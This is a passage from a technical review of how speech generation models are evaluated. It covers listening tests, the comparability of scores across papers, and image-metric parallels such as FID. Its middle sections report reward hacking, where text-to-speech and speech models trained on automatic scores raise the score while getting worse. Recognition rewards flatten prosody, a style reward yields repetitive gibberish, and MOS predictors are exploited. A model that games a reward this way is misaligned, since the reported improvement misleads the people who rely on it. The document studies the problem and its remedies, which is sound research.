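| 93 | 11 | 0.83 |
| 46 | 17 | 0.68 |
| 23 | 25 | 0.63 |
| 11 | 25 | 0.31 |

More ratings alone don't explain the extra differences. The 93-system test separated more pairs than the large test, even though it had only 128 ratings per system compared with 304. Listeners evidently rate good systems closer together, near the top of the scale, when the test also includes bad ones. This may have happened in the GSLM study too. If the same people heard the babble from the wav2vec systems, they had less of the scale left for separating HuBERT from real text.

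Listeners' ratings of older systems can fall when stronger ones join the test. In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) added four modern systems to a set from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge, a speech synthesis competition. According to Cooper and Yamagishi's summary, three of the older systems lost a full point but kept their order, and one difference between them was no longer significant.

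### The question and its wording

Papers on speech language models differ in what they ask listeners. Two of them report a naturalness score called N-MOS. Chen and colleagues asked how human-like the speech sounded, while *Long-Form Speech Generation with Spoken Language Models* (2024) told raters to ignore grammar and content and let them give half points.

Chiang, Huang and Lee (2023), in *Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS*, tested how much such choices matter. They had people rate the same 200 clips, from three text-to-speech systems and a human reader, under four sets of instructions:

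| Instruction | FastSpeech2 | Tacotron 2 | VITS | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How natural, with one-word labels for the scores | 3.11 | 3.16 | 3.40 | 4.28 |
| How natural, with a description of each score | 3.06 | 3.23 | 3.14 | 3.96 |
| How free of distortion | 3.00 | 3.20 | 3.98 | 4.57 |
| How natural, considering fluency, prosody, intonation, distortion and noise | 2.96 | 3.10 | 2.95 | 3.89 |

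VITS comes first among the synthesisers in two rows, second in one and last in another. The intervals are about ±0.1, so two averages need to differ by roughly 0.15 for the difference to be reliable. VITS's lead of 0.78 over Tacotron 2 on distortion is far larger, but Tacotron 2's leads in the two rows where VITS doesn't come first are 0.09 and 0.15. The instructions clearly changed the size of the gap, but it is less certain that they reversed the order.

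A different group of only nine people also rated the speech under each set of instructions. Chiang and colleagues gave the second set to another nine people in the United States, recruited through the same website, and this time VITS scored higher than Tacotron 2 (3.12 to 3.02). So the choice of listeners may explain some of the changes in rank.

A much larger experiment found that wording moved the scores but mostly left the ranking alone. Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?*, collected 15,360 ratings from 320 listeners, half of them native speakers of English and half of Japanese. The clips came from American and Japanese people reading English. These are the ratings for the human recordings, after software had cleaned up the noise:

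| How natural or human-like? | English listeners, American accent | English listeners, Japanese accent | Japanese listeners, American accent | Japanese listeners, Japanese accent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Natural" | 4.28 | 2.75 | 4.23 | 3.33 |
| "Human-like" | 3.95 | 2.89 | 4.00 | 3.65 |
| "Natural as native speech" | 3.96 | 2.51 | 4.18 | 2.78 |
| "Natural as non-native speech" | 3.96 | 2.91 | 3.54 | 3.10 |

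In a study by Onda and colleagues, English listeners gave real people with a Japanese accent 2.75 for naturalness, 1.53 below American speakers. Asking instead how human-like the speakers sounded reduced the gap to 1.06 for English listeners and from 0.90 to 0.35 for Japanese listeners. The researchers also ran each recording through three systems that take speech apart and rebuild it. The scores put the original and the three rebuilt versions in largely the same order, however the question was worded.

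Listeners' ranking of systems is therefore fairly reliable when the systems differ clearly. Chen and colleagues' two main models differ by only 0.21 in M-MOS, which is small enough that the wording could affect which one ranks higher.

### Who listens, and how many

Chiang and colleagues also gave 90 crowd workers a short test with ten pairs of clips. Each pair included one human recording, and the workers had to choose the more natural clip. Only 29 passed, and more than half showed no consistent preference for the human recordings, even though all of them had good track records on the platform.

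Before this screening, workers rated FastSpeech2 0.09 above Tacotron 2. Those who passed rated it 0.34 below, a significant difference. They also rated VITS 0.20 below human recordings, whereas earlier workers had given both the same score. The test itself partly produces that last change, since it selects people who prefer human recordings. But it didn't ask anyone to compare one synthesiser with another, so the reversal between FastSpeech2 and Tacotron 2 is more informative.

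Screening listeners can bias a study of prosody. Onda and colleagues included two clips with completely flat pitch and kept only listeners who rated both clips 1 or 2. This removes careless raters, but it also removes careful ones who don't mind a monotone. If a study of whether listeners penalise flat prosody used the same check, it would include only listeners who do.

Having too few listeners makes the published intervals too narrow. Camp, Kenter and colleagues (2023), in *MOS vs. AB*, repeated a large set of Google's listening tests, each with roughly 1,000 ratings. If σ is the standard error of one test's average, two runs should differ on average by

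expected difference = 2σ / √π

The usual formula for σ, which doesn't account for the habits of individual listeners, gave an expected difference of 0.024, but the actual difference was 0.068. When Camp and colleagues estimated σ by resampling whole listeners, the expected difference rose to 0.069.

The usual intervals were too narrow by a factor of about 2.8, as if 1,000 ratings contained only as much information as 125 independent ones. Applying that factor to Chen and colleagues' results would raise the margin of error on the M-MOS gap to 0.36, well above the gap of 0.21, and the margin on the naturalness gap to 0.42, about equal to the gap of 0.41.

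This calculation is pessimistic. Google tested each system separately, so a harsh group of listeners could lower one system's score but not the other's. If the same people rate both systems, much of that harshness cancels out when the scores are compared. Nobody can work out the right factor without knowing how many listeners took part in Chen and colleagues' study.

Adding listeners improves the reliability of a listening test more than adding clips does. In *Rethinking MUSHRA*, Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues (2024) drew small samples from a large set of Hindi ratings and compared each sample's ranking of the systems with the ranking from all the data. They needed at least 20 listeners for the two rankings to correlate above 0.9, and more than 30 listeners and 30 sentences for the correlation to stay above 0.95.

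### When good systems reach the ceiling

*Position* (2025), a critique of text-to-speech evaluation, points out that a five-point scale leaves little room at the top. In speech continuation, the practical ceiling is the score that human recordings receive, which is below five. Chen and colleagues' best system, which used SpeechTokenizer tokens, was already within 0.19 points of that ceiling for meaningfulness.

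Many researchers have moved to MUSHRA, a test in which listeners hear several versions of a sentence side by side and score each from 0 to 100. One version is a human recording labelled as the reference. In the Tamil part of the *Rethinking MUSHRA* study, the best synthesiser scored 71.4 and the human reference 85.2. Removing the label changed the scores to 76.6 and 78.7, narrowing the gap from 13.8 points to 2.1. In a direct comparison, listeners slightly preferred the synthesiser.

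Hsu and colleagues had raters judge each speech continuation against a real one, which could penalise a good continuation simply for being different.

A high rating also doesn't mean that speech passes for human. In *The State Of TTS*, Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues (2025) ran a MUSHRA test and asked people whether each clip came from a human or a machine. One synthesiser, XTTS, scored 76.6 on MUSHRA, above the 74.8 for human speech, but people took it for human only 41.8% of the time, compared with 70.7% for the real recordings. Another system, F5-TTS, scored nearly six points lower than XTTS on MUSHRA, yet people took it for human more often, 50.3% of the time.

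### Comparing scores from different papers

Cooper and Yamagishi point out that Tacotron 2 received lower listener ratings in later studies. It scored 4.53 in its original 2018 paper, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. The studies used different training data, vocoders, sentences and listeners, and they compared Tacotron 2 with different systems.

A simple model shows why such numbers don't transfer:

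average rating = a + b × quality + error

A rating depends partly on how generous the listeners are and how widely they spread their scores. Two systems in the same test share both effects. Generosity shifts their scores equally and spread changes only the size of the gap, so the better system still scores higher unless the error is too large. In separate tests, both effects can differ. GSLM's HuBERT system scored 4.01 and Chen and colleagues' token-only model scored 3.24, but this doesn't mean that speech models got worse between 2021 and 2025.

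Including human recordings in every test helps to correct for a, but not for b. Ratings may be even less reliable than this model implies, because new instructions can change which qualities listeners judge. VITS's rating rose by 0.84 points when the question changed from overall naturalness to distortion, while the ratings of the other two synthesisers hardly changed.

Listener scores hold steady when the test stays the same. When Google repeated its tests within about a year, using the same clips and questions, scores shifted by only 0.015 on average. Most papers give too little detail for anyone to repeat their tests this way. Of 80 speech synthesis papers that Chiang and colleagues surveyed, 51 left out the instructions given to raters and 68 did not explain how they screened raters.

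### Other ways to ask people

Ordinary ratings are cheap. Chiang and colleagues paid nine people $10 each to rate all 200 clips, which comes to 5 cents a rating. Other methods cost more or measure something narrower.

**Paired preference.** Listeners hear two clips and choose the better one. In the repeated Google tests, the difference between two systems correlated at 0.98 from one run to the next when listeners compared them directly, and at 0.84 when it came from separate MOS tests. The drawback is the number of pairs, which for N systems is

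N × (N − 1) / 2

Kando and colleagues used 10,500 judgments to rate 21 systems. At their rate of 120 judgments a pair, comparing all 210 pairs of those systems would have taken 25,200. They sensibly used the ratings and an AI judge to choose four finalists, then directly compared those four, which make only 6 pairs.

A paired test doesn't separate content from delivery, because listeners asked which clip is more meaningful may still choose the one with the nicer voice. A tie also doesn't show that synthetic speech is indistinguishable from human speech. StyleTTS2's developers reported that listeners preferred it to recordings from a standard English dataset, but in *The State Of TTS*, people judged its speech to be human 61% of the time, compared with 78% for the real recordings.

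Asking listeners to type what they hear measures intelligibility without asking their opinion. SynSIG explains that the Blizzard Challenge uses grammatical but meaningless sentences so that listeners can't guess a word from its context. Speech continuation has no script to mark transcripts against, so researchers could instead check whether several listeners write the same words, or whether one listener's transcript changes after a second hearing.

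Transcribing speech takes longer than rating it, since a ten-second continuation has about 30 words, and people make mistakes even when the speech is clear. The GSLM listeners got 6.7% of characters wrong on original LibriSpeech recordings, 10.8% on speech rebuilt with the 200-cluster HuBERT system, and 10.7% on the correct text read by a synthesiser. The HuBERT system's decoder was about as intelligible as ordinary text-to-speech, at least when it was rebuilding a real person's speech.

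A listener could hear a clip once and then answer a comprehension question about it. This method comes closest to testing whether the speech conveyed its meaning. But someone has to write a question for every clip, and a rambling continuation of an audiobook may not contain anything to ask about. The method suits spoken assistants better, because every system can answer the same request and the facts in a good answer are known in advance.

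People can grade a transcript of the speech without hearing the voice. The rules that Higuchi and colleagues gave their AI judge would work for human readers too: forgive an isolated transcription slip, ignore an unfinished last phrase, and mark down contradictions, loops and phrases copied from the prompt. This takes little effort, apart from checking that the speech recogniser hasn't corrected the model's mistakes.

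The difference between such a grade and an M-MOS would reflect more than delivery, because people judge the same words differently when they read them than when they hear them. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compared preferences for the same answers as text and as audio. Length influenced listeners less than readers, and preferences changed differently from prompt to prompt, so no fixed correction would convert one kind of judgment into the other. Hearing a text may even make bad wording easier to notice, as *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) suggests happened when crowd workers listened to translations.

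### Is it a mistake to mix content and delivery?

Chen and colleagues defend M-MOS on the grounds that a spoken assistant has to get its meaning across by voice. On this view, scoring a transcript gives the model credit for words that never reached the listener.

This is a good argument for letting intelligibility affect the score. It is a weaker defence of the ratings collected, because raters reportedly often had to replay the token-only model's speech several times to follow it. A user in conversation would not normally replay a reply. If M-MOS is meant to measure what people understand in one hearing, the software should play each clip only once.

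Nor does the argument justify a lower mark for meaning from a listener who understood everything and simply disliked the voice.

Even where mixing is reasonable, nobody has decided how much each part should count. Suppose that a rater's score is

score = w × content + (1 − w) × delivery

and that model A deserves 4.0 for content and 2.5 for delivery, while model B deserves 3.4 and 3.8. With w at 0.8, A wins by 3.70 to 3.48. With w at 0.6, B wins by 3.56 to 3.40. The right weight depends on the product. An assistant that reads out medical instructions needs a higher w than one that tells bedtime stories, but in an M-MOS test each rater chooses a weight without being aware of it.

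One remedy is to make the weight given to each feature of the speech explicit, as Varadhan and colleagues did in their MUSHRA study. Raters marked pronunciation, pauses, rhythm, voice quality and other features on a scoresheet, and a formula combined the marks. The standard deviation of the scores fell by 43% in Hindi and 53% in Tamil. Some of that fall is automatic, since everyone used the same formula, but a product team could at least see the weights and change them.

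Whether mixing is an error therefore depends on the claim. Someone choosing a voice assistant may reasonably prefer the model with the higher M-MOS if the listeners and conditions resemble real use. A researcher who wants to show that a model has learned more about language can't rely on that score, because a better decoder could raise it even if the words stayed the same.

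## What happens when speech models are trained on automatic scores

Researchers also use automatic scores to train speech models. Qualities of the speech that a score doesn't measure can then get worse even as the score improves. Most of the experiments concern text-to-speech, where the words are given and the model determines only how they are spoken.

In one common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model produces several versions of the same sentence. An automatic score, now called the *reward*, grades each one. Training then makes the tokens in the better versions more probable and those in the worse versions less probable. The size of the adjustment depends on each version's *advantage*:

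advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If four readings get rewards of 0.98, 0.97, 0.97 and 0.96, their advantages are 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5 would give the same advantages, so tiny differences in reward can affect training as much as large ones. If the first reading scored higher because its flat pitch made it slightly easier to transcribe, training makes flat pitch more likely. A reward that doesn't measure pitch can't correct this, and the effect can build up over many updates.

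Another method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains a model on pairs of versions to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. It has the same weakness if an automatic score picks the better version. *Reward hacking* means that a model raises its reward without the improvement that the reward is supposed to measure.

### Fewer transcription errors and flatter speech

Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, started with a Korean text-to-speech model that they had fine-tuned on 18 hours of one woman's call-centre conversations. They then applied GRPO with a reward based on speech recognition:

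reward = 1 / (0.6 / U₁ + 0.4 / U₂)

U₁ falls from 1 towards 0 as the character error rate rises, and U₂ falls in the same way as the recogniser's negative log-likelihood rises. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of the two, so a poor result on either lowers the whole reward.

To compare the models, 27 people cast 596 votes on which of two clips had the more natural pitch and flow. The researchers converted the votes to Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a 400-point lead means expected odds of ten to one.

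| Model | Characters wrong (%) | Elo from listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 2.90 | 1150 |
| GRPO, recognition reward | 2.20 | 754 |
| GRPO, with speaker similarity added | 42.63 | 879 |
| DPO on human choices, round 1 | 5.80 | 1097 |
| DPO on human choices, round 2 | 3.60 | 1190 |
| DPO on human choices, round 3 | 3.30 | 1064 |

Training on the recognition reward removed about a quarter of the errors, but Elo fell by 396 points, which implies that listeners would prefer the original model about 91% of the time. The pitch of the speech had become close to a monotone. Adding speaker similarity to the reward raised similarity, but the model often failed to stop at the end of a sentence.

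*Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text-to-Speech with Large Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite result with the same formula and weights. The starting model was CosyVoice2. Ten native speakers of each language rated naturalness. Errors are counted in words for English and in characters for the other languages.

| Language | Errors before (%) | Errors after (%) | Naturalness before | Naturalness after |
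|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.41 | 1.07 | 4.42 | 4.58 |
| English | 2.46 | 2.30 | 4.22 | 4.43 |
| Japanese | 12.45 | 9.09 | 4.10 | 4.29 |
| Korean | 8.58 | 6.16 | 4.18 | 4.30 |

Several differences could explain why listeners liked one result and not the other. CosyVoice2 was trained on 4,000 sentences, compared with 1.6 million for the Korean model. Its training also penalized drifting from the starting model, while Shin and colleagues don't mention such a penalty for the Korean model. In CosyVoice2, the reward changes only the network that predicts semantic tokens, and a separate network adds acoustic detail. The Korean model is based on Llasa-1B, whose tokens go straight to the decoder, so the reward can affect pitch more directly.

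The CosyVoice2 experiment also covered Llasa-1B, whose Chinese error rate fell from 7.73% to 1.30%, but listeners noticed no significant improvement in naturalness. This suggests that the type of token matters, but nobody has changed these factors one at a time. The listeners also answered different questions, and better pronunciation could raise a rating of overall naturalness even if the melody became a little flatter.

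Rewards of this kind are still in use. *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (October 2026) describes a system trained on word error rate and speaker similarity, neither of which directly measures pitch movement or timing.

### Training on words, style or both

In *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of two rewards. Their model speaks lines from Chinese dramas in a style that suits the character and scene. One reward was the character error rate, and the other was a style score. To compute the style score, a separate speech model is given the generated line and calculates the mean log-probability of the actor's real recording of the same line. The real recording should be easier to predict if the two styles match.

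Forty-eight listeners rated how well the delivery fitted the role on a scale from 0.5 to 5. They were told to ignore differences in voice and audio quality.

| Reward | Characters wrong (%) | Style score | Listeners' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.33 | −4.73 | 3.18 |
| Character errors only | 0.78 | −4.75 | 2.33 |
| Style only | 61.14 | −4.59 | 1.15 |
| Both | 1.13 | −4.64 | 3.58 |

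When character errors were the only reward, the recogniser transcribed the speech more accurately, but the speech became flatter and its rating fell by 0.85. This agrees with the Korean result, although these listeners judged how well the speech fit a role rather than its naturalness in general. When style was the only reward, the model added repetitive sound patterns to the ends of its lines. It got the best style score of the four and by far the worst rating.

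The style score had looked reliable in a separate check with 32 expert listeners. When two clips' style scores differed by more than 0.1, the higher-scoring clip also had the higher human rating over 80% of the time. Training a model on the style score alone raised its average score by 0.135 and lowered its human rating by two points. The style score agreed with listeners on ordinary clips, but evidently not on speech from a model trained to raise that score.

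### Training on predicted ratings

A MOS predictor might seem a safer reward because it learns from people's ratings, and in one experiment it worked. In *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Speech Diffusion Models Using Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Chen, Byun and colleagues (2025) used UTMOS to train WaveGrad 2, which makes speech by gradually removing noise. The UTMOS score rose from 2.90 to 3.65, and the score from NISQA, a predictor not used in training, rose from 3.74 to 4.02. Eleven listeners compared 20 pairs of clips and preferred the trained model 67% of the time and the original 14%.

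The listeners heard an earlier version of the trained model, so their votes and the final scores are for slightly different speech. The starting model also had a lot of room to improve on UTMOS, where real recordings scored 4.20. If its main faults were noise and distortion, MOS predictors detect those well.

Alavi and Williamson (2026), in *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*, tested how easily a model could exploit several predictors. They trained a small network to make slight changes to a recording's codec representation, with the predicted rating as its reward. They counted a recording as hacked if its score rose by more than 0.3 while at least one independent measure, such as the word error rate, got worse. These are the averages over five attacking networks for each predictor:

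| Predictor | Recordings hacked | Average rise in score |
|---|---|---|
| NISQA | 89.6% | 0.95 |
| SSL-MOS | 20.5% | 0.19 |
| DNSMOS | 13.6% | 0.12 |
| UTMOS | 5.7% | 0.14 |

UTMOS was the hardest to exploit in this test, but Alavi and Williamson point to a stronger attack that severely degrades clean speech without lowering its UTMOS score. Their own changes to the recordings were mild, and they didn't ask listeners whether the speech sounded worse.

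They also trained a network that removes background noise, using SSL-MOS as the reward. The predicted rating rose by 0.26. PESQ, a formula that estimates quality by comparing speech with a clean recording, fell by 0.23, and a measure of distortion worsened by 6.1 decibels. This looks like reward hacking, but again there are no human ratings. PESQ isn't a safe substitute for them, because an earlier noise-removal system trained on PESQ scored a very high 3.82 but did very badly in a listening test. The evidence that training on MOS predictors harms speech is therefore weaker than the evidence about recognition rewards.

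### Align-SLM, where the ratings also rose

Of these cases, Align-SLM is the closest to the speech continuation task in the earlier comparisons. Lin and colleagues had TWIST continue each spoken prompt several times. Whisper transcribed the continuations, and a text model, Mistral 7B, graded the transcripts from 1 to 5. Continuations graded 3 or higher became the preferred examples for DPO, and those that were graded 1 or were too repetitive became the rejected ones. A second round raised these thresholds to 4 and 2.

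These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter version that listeners rated:

| Score | TWIST | Align-SLM | Real continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral grade (the reward) | 2.03 | 3.22 | 2.89 |
| GPT-4o grade | 2.70 | 3.56 | 4.25 |
| M-MOS | 3.48 ± 0.07 | 3.73 ± 0.06 | 3.50 ± 0.07 |
| sWUGGY | 73.5 | 75.5 | – |
| sBLIMP | 58.8 | 61.4 | – |

The M-MOS gain of 0.25 is well outside the combined margin of 0.09. The GSLM2 paper lists scores of 77.9 on sWUGGY and 62.3 on sBLIMP, but these are for a different version, which was trained on more data and has no listener ratings.

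Mistral graded Align-SLM above real audiobook continuations, while GPT-4o, which played no part in the training, graded it well below them. This suggests that Align-SLM learned some features that Mistral in particular scores highly, as well as better wording. Listeners also rated Align-SLM above the real continuations, which they heard as audio rebuilt from tokens. Lin and colleagues suggest that a passage from the middle of a book may depend on context that listeners don't have. But the same listeners also rated the original TWIST as highly as real text, and that tie is as doubtful as the one in the GSLM study.

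Lin and colleagues didn't ask listeners to rate naturalness. The score from a MOS predictor rose from 3.80 to 4.09 after training, but such predictors can fail to detect bad prosody. TWIST's tokens encode little prosody, so the training probably had less of it to damage.

A smaller version of Align-SLM shows how much the choice of reward matters. Lin and colleagues trained one model to lower its ASR perplexity and another to raise its Mistral grade:

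| Reward | Perplexity | sBLIMP | GPT-4o grade | Picks the real story ending (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 114.9 | 56.8 | 1.82 | 69.7 |
| Perplexity | 52.1 | 58.9 | 1.85 | 67.7 |
| Mistral grade | 100.5 | 58.1 | 2.06 | 74.2 |

Training on perplexity more than halved it and produced the best grammar score, but the GPT-4o grade hardly changed. The model also became slightly worse at telling the real ending of a story from one chosen at random. The researchers had already excluded repetitive continuations from the preferred examples, so simple repetition is unlikely to explain the result.

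### What the remedies cost

**Several rewards.** Ren and colleagues combined their two rewards like this:

reward = style score + 15 − 10 × character error rate

The reward was zero if more than 20% of characters were wrong, so expressive gibberish earned nothing. Accuracy was slightly lower, with 1.13% of characters wrong instead of 0.78%. However, the style score requires a real recording of every training line. *StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report* (2026) describes multiplying a style score by a measure of transcription accuracy, which also prevents good style from making up for wrong words. *EmphTTS* (2026) adds a reward for placing emphasis correctly.

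In *Post-Training Speech Enhancement Language Models with Perceptual Rewards*, a study of noise removal, listeners preferred a model trained on DNSMOS, UTMOS and word error rate together to models trained on any one of them. But adding rewards doesn't always help, as the Korean model with the speaker-similarity term showed. A combination can also leave out something simple, such as length. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets* (2025), the model learned to cut its speech off early. The researchers reduced this by gradually increasing the reward to full strength and adjusting the learning rate.

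**A limit on drift.** Training can include a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The usual one, a KL penalty, grows as the new model's probabilities diverge from the old ones. Chen, Byun and colleagues compared two KL methods with their own, which penalises the model for getting worse at its original training task:

| Method | UTMOS (the reward) | NISQA | Words wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
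| Before training | 2.90 | 3.74 | 1.5 |
| No limit | 2.69 | 2.96 | 2.1 |
| KL penalty beside the reward | 3.18 | 3.76 | 1.1 |
| KL penalty inside the reward | 3.02 | 3.73 | 1.3 |
| Original training task | 3.65 | 4.02 | 1.2 |

The KL penalties kept training stable but allowed only small gains. Without a penalty, even the reward fell, so that run failed for some reason other than reward hacking. A weak penalty may not prevent reward hacking. Ren and colleagues used a weight of 0.001, and training on a single reward still went wrong, while the successful CosyVoice2 experiment used 0.1.

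**Rewards for the text only.** In *WavAlign*, Chen and colleagues found that rewarding a dialogue model's whole output often improved the meaning of its replies but made the speech less natural. They therefore applied the reward only to the text tokens the model produces alongside its speech, and used ordinary training on example recordings to keep the speech stable. Training on these examples always makes up at least 20% of the training objective, and more when the model's replies are all poor or all similar. The method can't be used with models that produce only speech tokens, and it doesn't use the reward to improve delivery directly.

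**A reward that is harder to exploit.** In *RRPO*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a speech model using an emotion classifier's output as the reward, and the model learned to add mouth clicks and harsh consonants. They then retrained the classifier on 10,000 recordings that people had labelled by emotion, using softened labels, mixed clips and deliberately misleading inputs. Using the new classifier as the reward raised naturalness from 3.61 to 3.81, a gain slightly larger than the combined margin of 0.16.

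Alavi and Williamson tried to repair SSL-MOS by training it on examples of successful hacks. With the repaired predictor as the reward, their noise-removal network's PESQ score fell by only 0.03 instead of 0.23, but distortion still worsened by 5.8 decibels. The repair also lowered the predictor's average rank correlation with listeners across 12 other collections of rated speech, from 0.73 to 0.64. Training it on randomly altered recordings instead limited the PESQ loss just as well and lowered the correlation only to 0.70.

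In each of three DPO rounds, Shin and colleagues collected 200 human choices between pairs of new clips from the latest model. This avoided the monotone speech, but only the second round produced a model with a higher Elo rating than the original. Its lead was 40 points, which could easily be due to chance with about 130 votes per model. The error rate was also higher than the original model's after every round. They describe DPO as restoring prosody, but they applied it to the original model, not the monotone one, so they haven't shown that it can restore prosody that a model has lost.

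Human judgments are more useful if they train a reward that can be reused. In *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had listeners rank six speech synthesisers that read the same sentences in the same voices. They used the rankings, with human recordings at the top, to train a critic that compares generated speech with a person's reading of the same sentence. The critic also correctly ranked two synthesisers that weren't in its training data. Cai and colleagues report that using it as a reward made prosody sound more natural without raising the word error rate.

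The critic's training included speech with shortened pauses as examples of poor rhythm, so a model could raise its reward by speaking for longer. Cai and colleagues had to add a separate penalty for implausible durations. The critic still needs a matching human recording for every sentence it scores.

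## The same disagreement in text and image generation

Automatic scores also disagree with human judgments in image generation and machine translation. By 2015, image-generation researchers had explained why a model can assign good probabilities and still produce bad samples. Machine translation researchers have found correlations between automatic scores and human ratings that depend on a few very bad systems, much as the GSLM correlations depend on wav2vec. Their methods for checking and correcting a score also work for speech, within limits.

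### Good probabilities and bad samples

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, give a short argument that likelihood guarantees very little about samples. Take an excellent image model p and a useless one q that produces only noise. Build a third model that uses p 1% of the time and q the other 99%. The probability it assigns to an image x is

0.01 × p(x) + 0.99 × q(x)

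This can't be less than its first term, so

log(0.01 × p(x) + 0.99 × q(x)) ≥ log p(x) − log 100

The mixture produces noise 99% of the time, but its log-likelihood for each image is at most log 100, or about 4.6, below that of the excellent model. This difference would hardly be noticeable, because the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands even for a tiny colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which contains 3,072 numbers.

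The same trick lets a speech model keep its sWUGGY score while 99% of its unprompted speech is noise. Suppose that for each recording the model uses a good model with probability 1% and random draws from 200 tokens with probability 99%, again choosing at the start. The random draws produce any particular 25-token word with probability 1 in 200²⁵, which is too small to matter, so the log-probabilities of "brick" and "blick" both fall by 4.6. If the two recordings have the same number of tokens, the same word still scores higher. If they differ by a token or two, the ranking will rarely change.

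The argument fails when the mixture is given a prompt, because three seconds of real speech are so improbable under the random draws that the mixture would almost certainly continue with the good model. Theis and colleagues make the equivalent point about filling in the missing part of a picture.

A variation does cover prompted speech. If the model has a 1% chance of drawing a random token at each step, its log-probability falls by at most about 0.01 per token, but about 92% of ten-second continuations will contain at least one random token.

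A model can also have perfect samples but assign very low probabilities to new images, as a program would if it stored its training images and showed one at random. Similarly, a speech system that replayed audiobooks would get excellent ratings from listeners, who couldn't tell that the speech was copied. So the argument counts against judging a model by either samples or likelihood alone.

These invented models show only that a good score on either measure doesn't guarantee a good score on the other. With real models, the two can agree. Theis and colleagues cite an experiment in which models with higher likelihoods produced image patches that fooled people more often. But they warn that the correlation might disappear with a different set of models, because the patches were small and all the models had been trained for likelihood. The speech results look similar. sWUGGY scores agreed with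 listeners across three settings of Chen and colleagues' design but disagreed when the design changed.

### The Fréchet distance

Many image models can't easily compute a likelihood, so researchers usually score the images they generate. The standard score is the Fréchet Inception distance (FID). An older image classifier called Inception turns each image into 2,048 numbers, or features. A researcher does this for a large set of real images and a large set of generated ones, often 50,000 of each, then compares the averages and the spreads:

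FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

Here μᵣ and μ_g are the average features of the real and generated images. Σᵣ and Σ_g are their covariance matrices, which describe how the features vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With a single feature, the formula is much simpler:

(difference in averages)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

If real images average 5.0 on that feature with a standard deviation of 2.0, and generated ones average 5.5 with a standard deviation of 1.6, the distance is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. A lower distance is better, and it describes the whole set of generated images, not any individual image.

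Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, compared FID with the judgments of more than 1,000 paid participants. People saw one image at a time, either real or from one of 41 generators, and said whether it was real or fake. The more often they were wrong, the more realistic the generator, up to the 50% expected from guessing. These are the results for pictures of bedrooms, ordered by FID:

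| Generator | Type | People's errors | FID | Same distance with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-Projected GAN | GAN | 15% | 1.79 | 548 |
| ADM-dropout | diffusion | 39% | 2.20 | 60 |
| Projected GAN | GAN | 14% | 2.23 | 636 |
| StyleGAN | GAN | 22% | 2.65 | 240 |
| Unleashing Transformers | transformer | 21% | 3.58 | 440 |
| iDDPM | diffusion | 30% | 4.54 | 166 |
| DDPM | diffusion | 27% | 5.18 | 230 |
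| Consistency model | consistency | 16% | 8.27 | 429 |

ADM-dropout and Projected GAN have almost the same FID, yet people misjudged images nearly three times as often with ADM-dropout. Across the eight generators, the rank correlation between FID and realism is −0.17, where a positive number means agreement. This and the other rank correlations for image generators are new calculations from the published tables. GANs, an older family that learns by trying to fool a second network, scored better on FID than diffusion models, but people found diffusion models more convincing.

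Stein and colleagues traced much of the problem to Inception. The network was trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and the features it extracts reflect that task. In pictures of faces, the regions that most affected FID were typically outside the face.

Replacing Inception with DINOv2, a newer network that learned from images without category labels, raises the rank correlation with human judgments to 0.98 for bedrooms. Across 11 generators trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the correlation is about 0.82. But for nine generators of faces, it is 0.42 with Inception and 0.38 with DINOv2, so the replacement doesn't help there. The researchers picked DINOv2 from nine networks after testing them against these same human judgments, which tends to inflate the winner's score. DINOv2 is a better default than Inception, but the bedroom result overstates the improvement.

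Realism judgments are also incomplete, because someone who sees one image at a time can't notice that a model keeps producing similar ones. In one pair of models, people found the less varied model's images more realistic, but that model ranked worse by DINOv2 distance.

### Images closer to the data than real images

FID was still widely used in 2026, and by then the best generators scored better on it than real images. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) report an FID of 1.68 for real ImageNet validation images, which is above zero because they are compared with a different set, the training images. Their best generator reached 0.72. Taken literally, these scores mean that its images resemble the training images more than other real images do.

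In a paired comparison, people preferred real validation images to those of the strongest generator tested, which had an FID of 0.77. But they preferred each of the new models to the one it started from. FID therefore correctly indicated a large improvement, but wrongly implied that the strongest generator had reached the quality of real images.

Yang and colleagues got these scores by training directly on the Fréchet distance, with the dangers that any training against a score brings. They also trained versions of a smaller generator with distances from other networks. The last column below uses CLIP, a network that learned from images with captions and that took no part in the training:

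| Images | FID | Distance with CLIP (real images = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Real validation images | 1.68 | 1.0 |
| Generator before further training | 3.31 | 23.3 |
| Trained on Inception features | 0.81 | 21.1 |
| Trained on SigLIP features | 7.71 | 10.8 |
| Trained on Inception, SigLIP and MAE | 0.94 | 9.8 |

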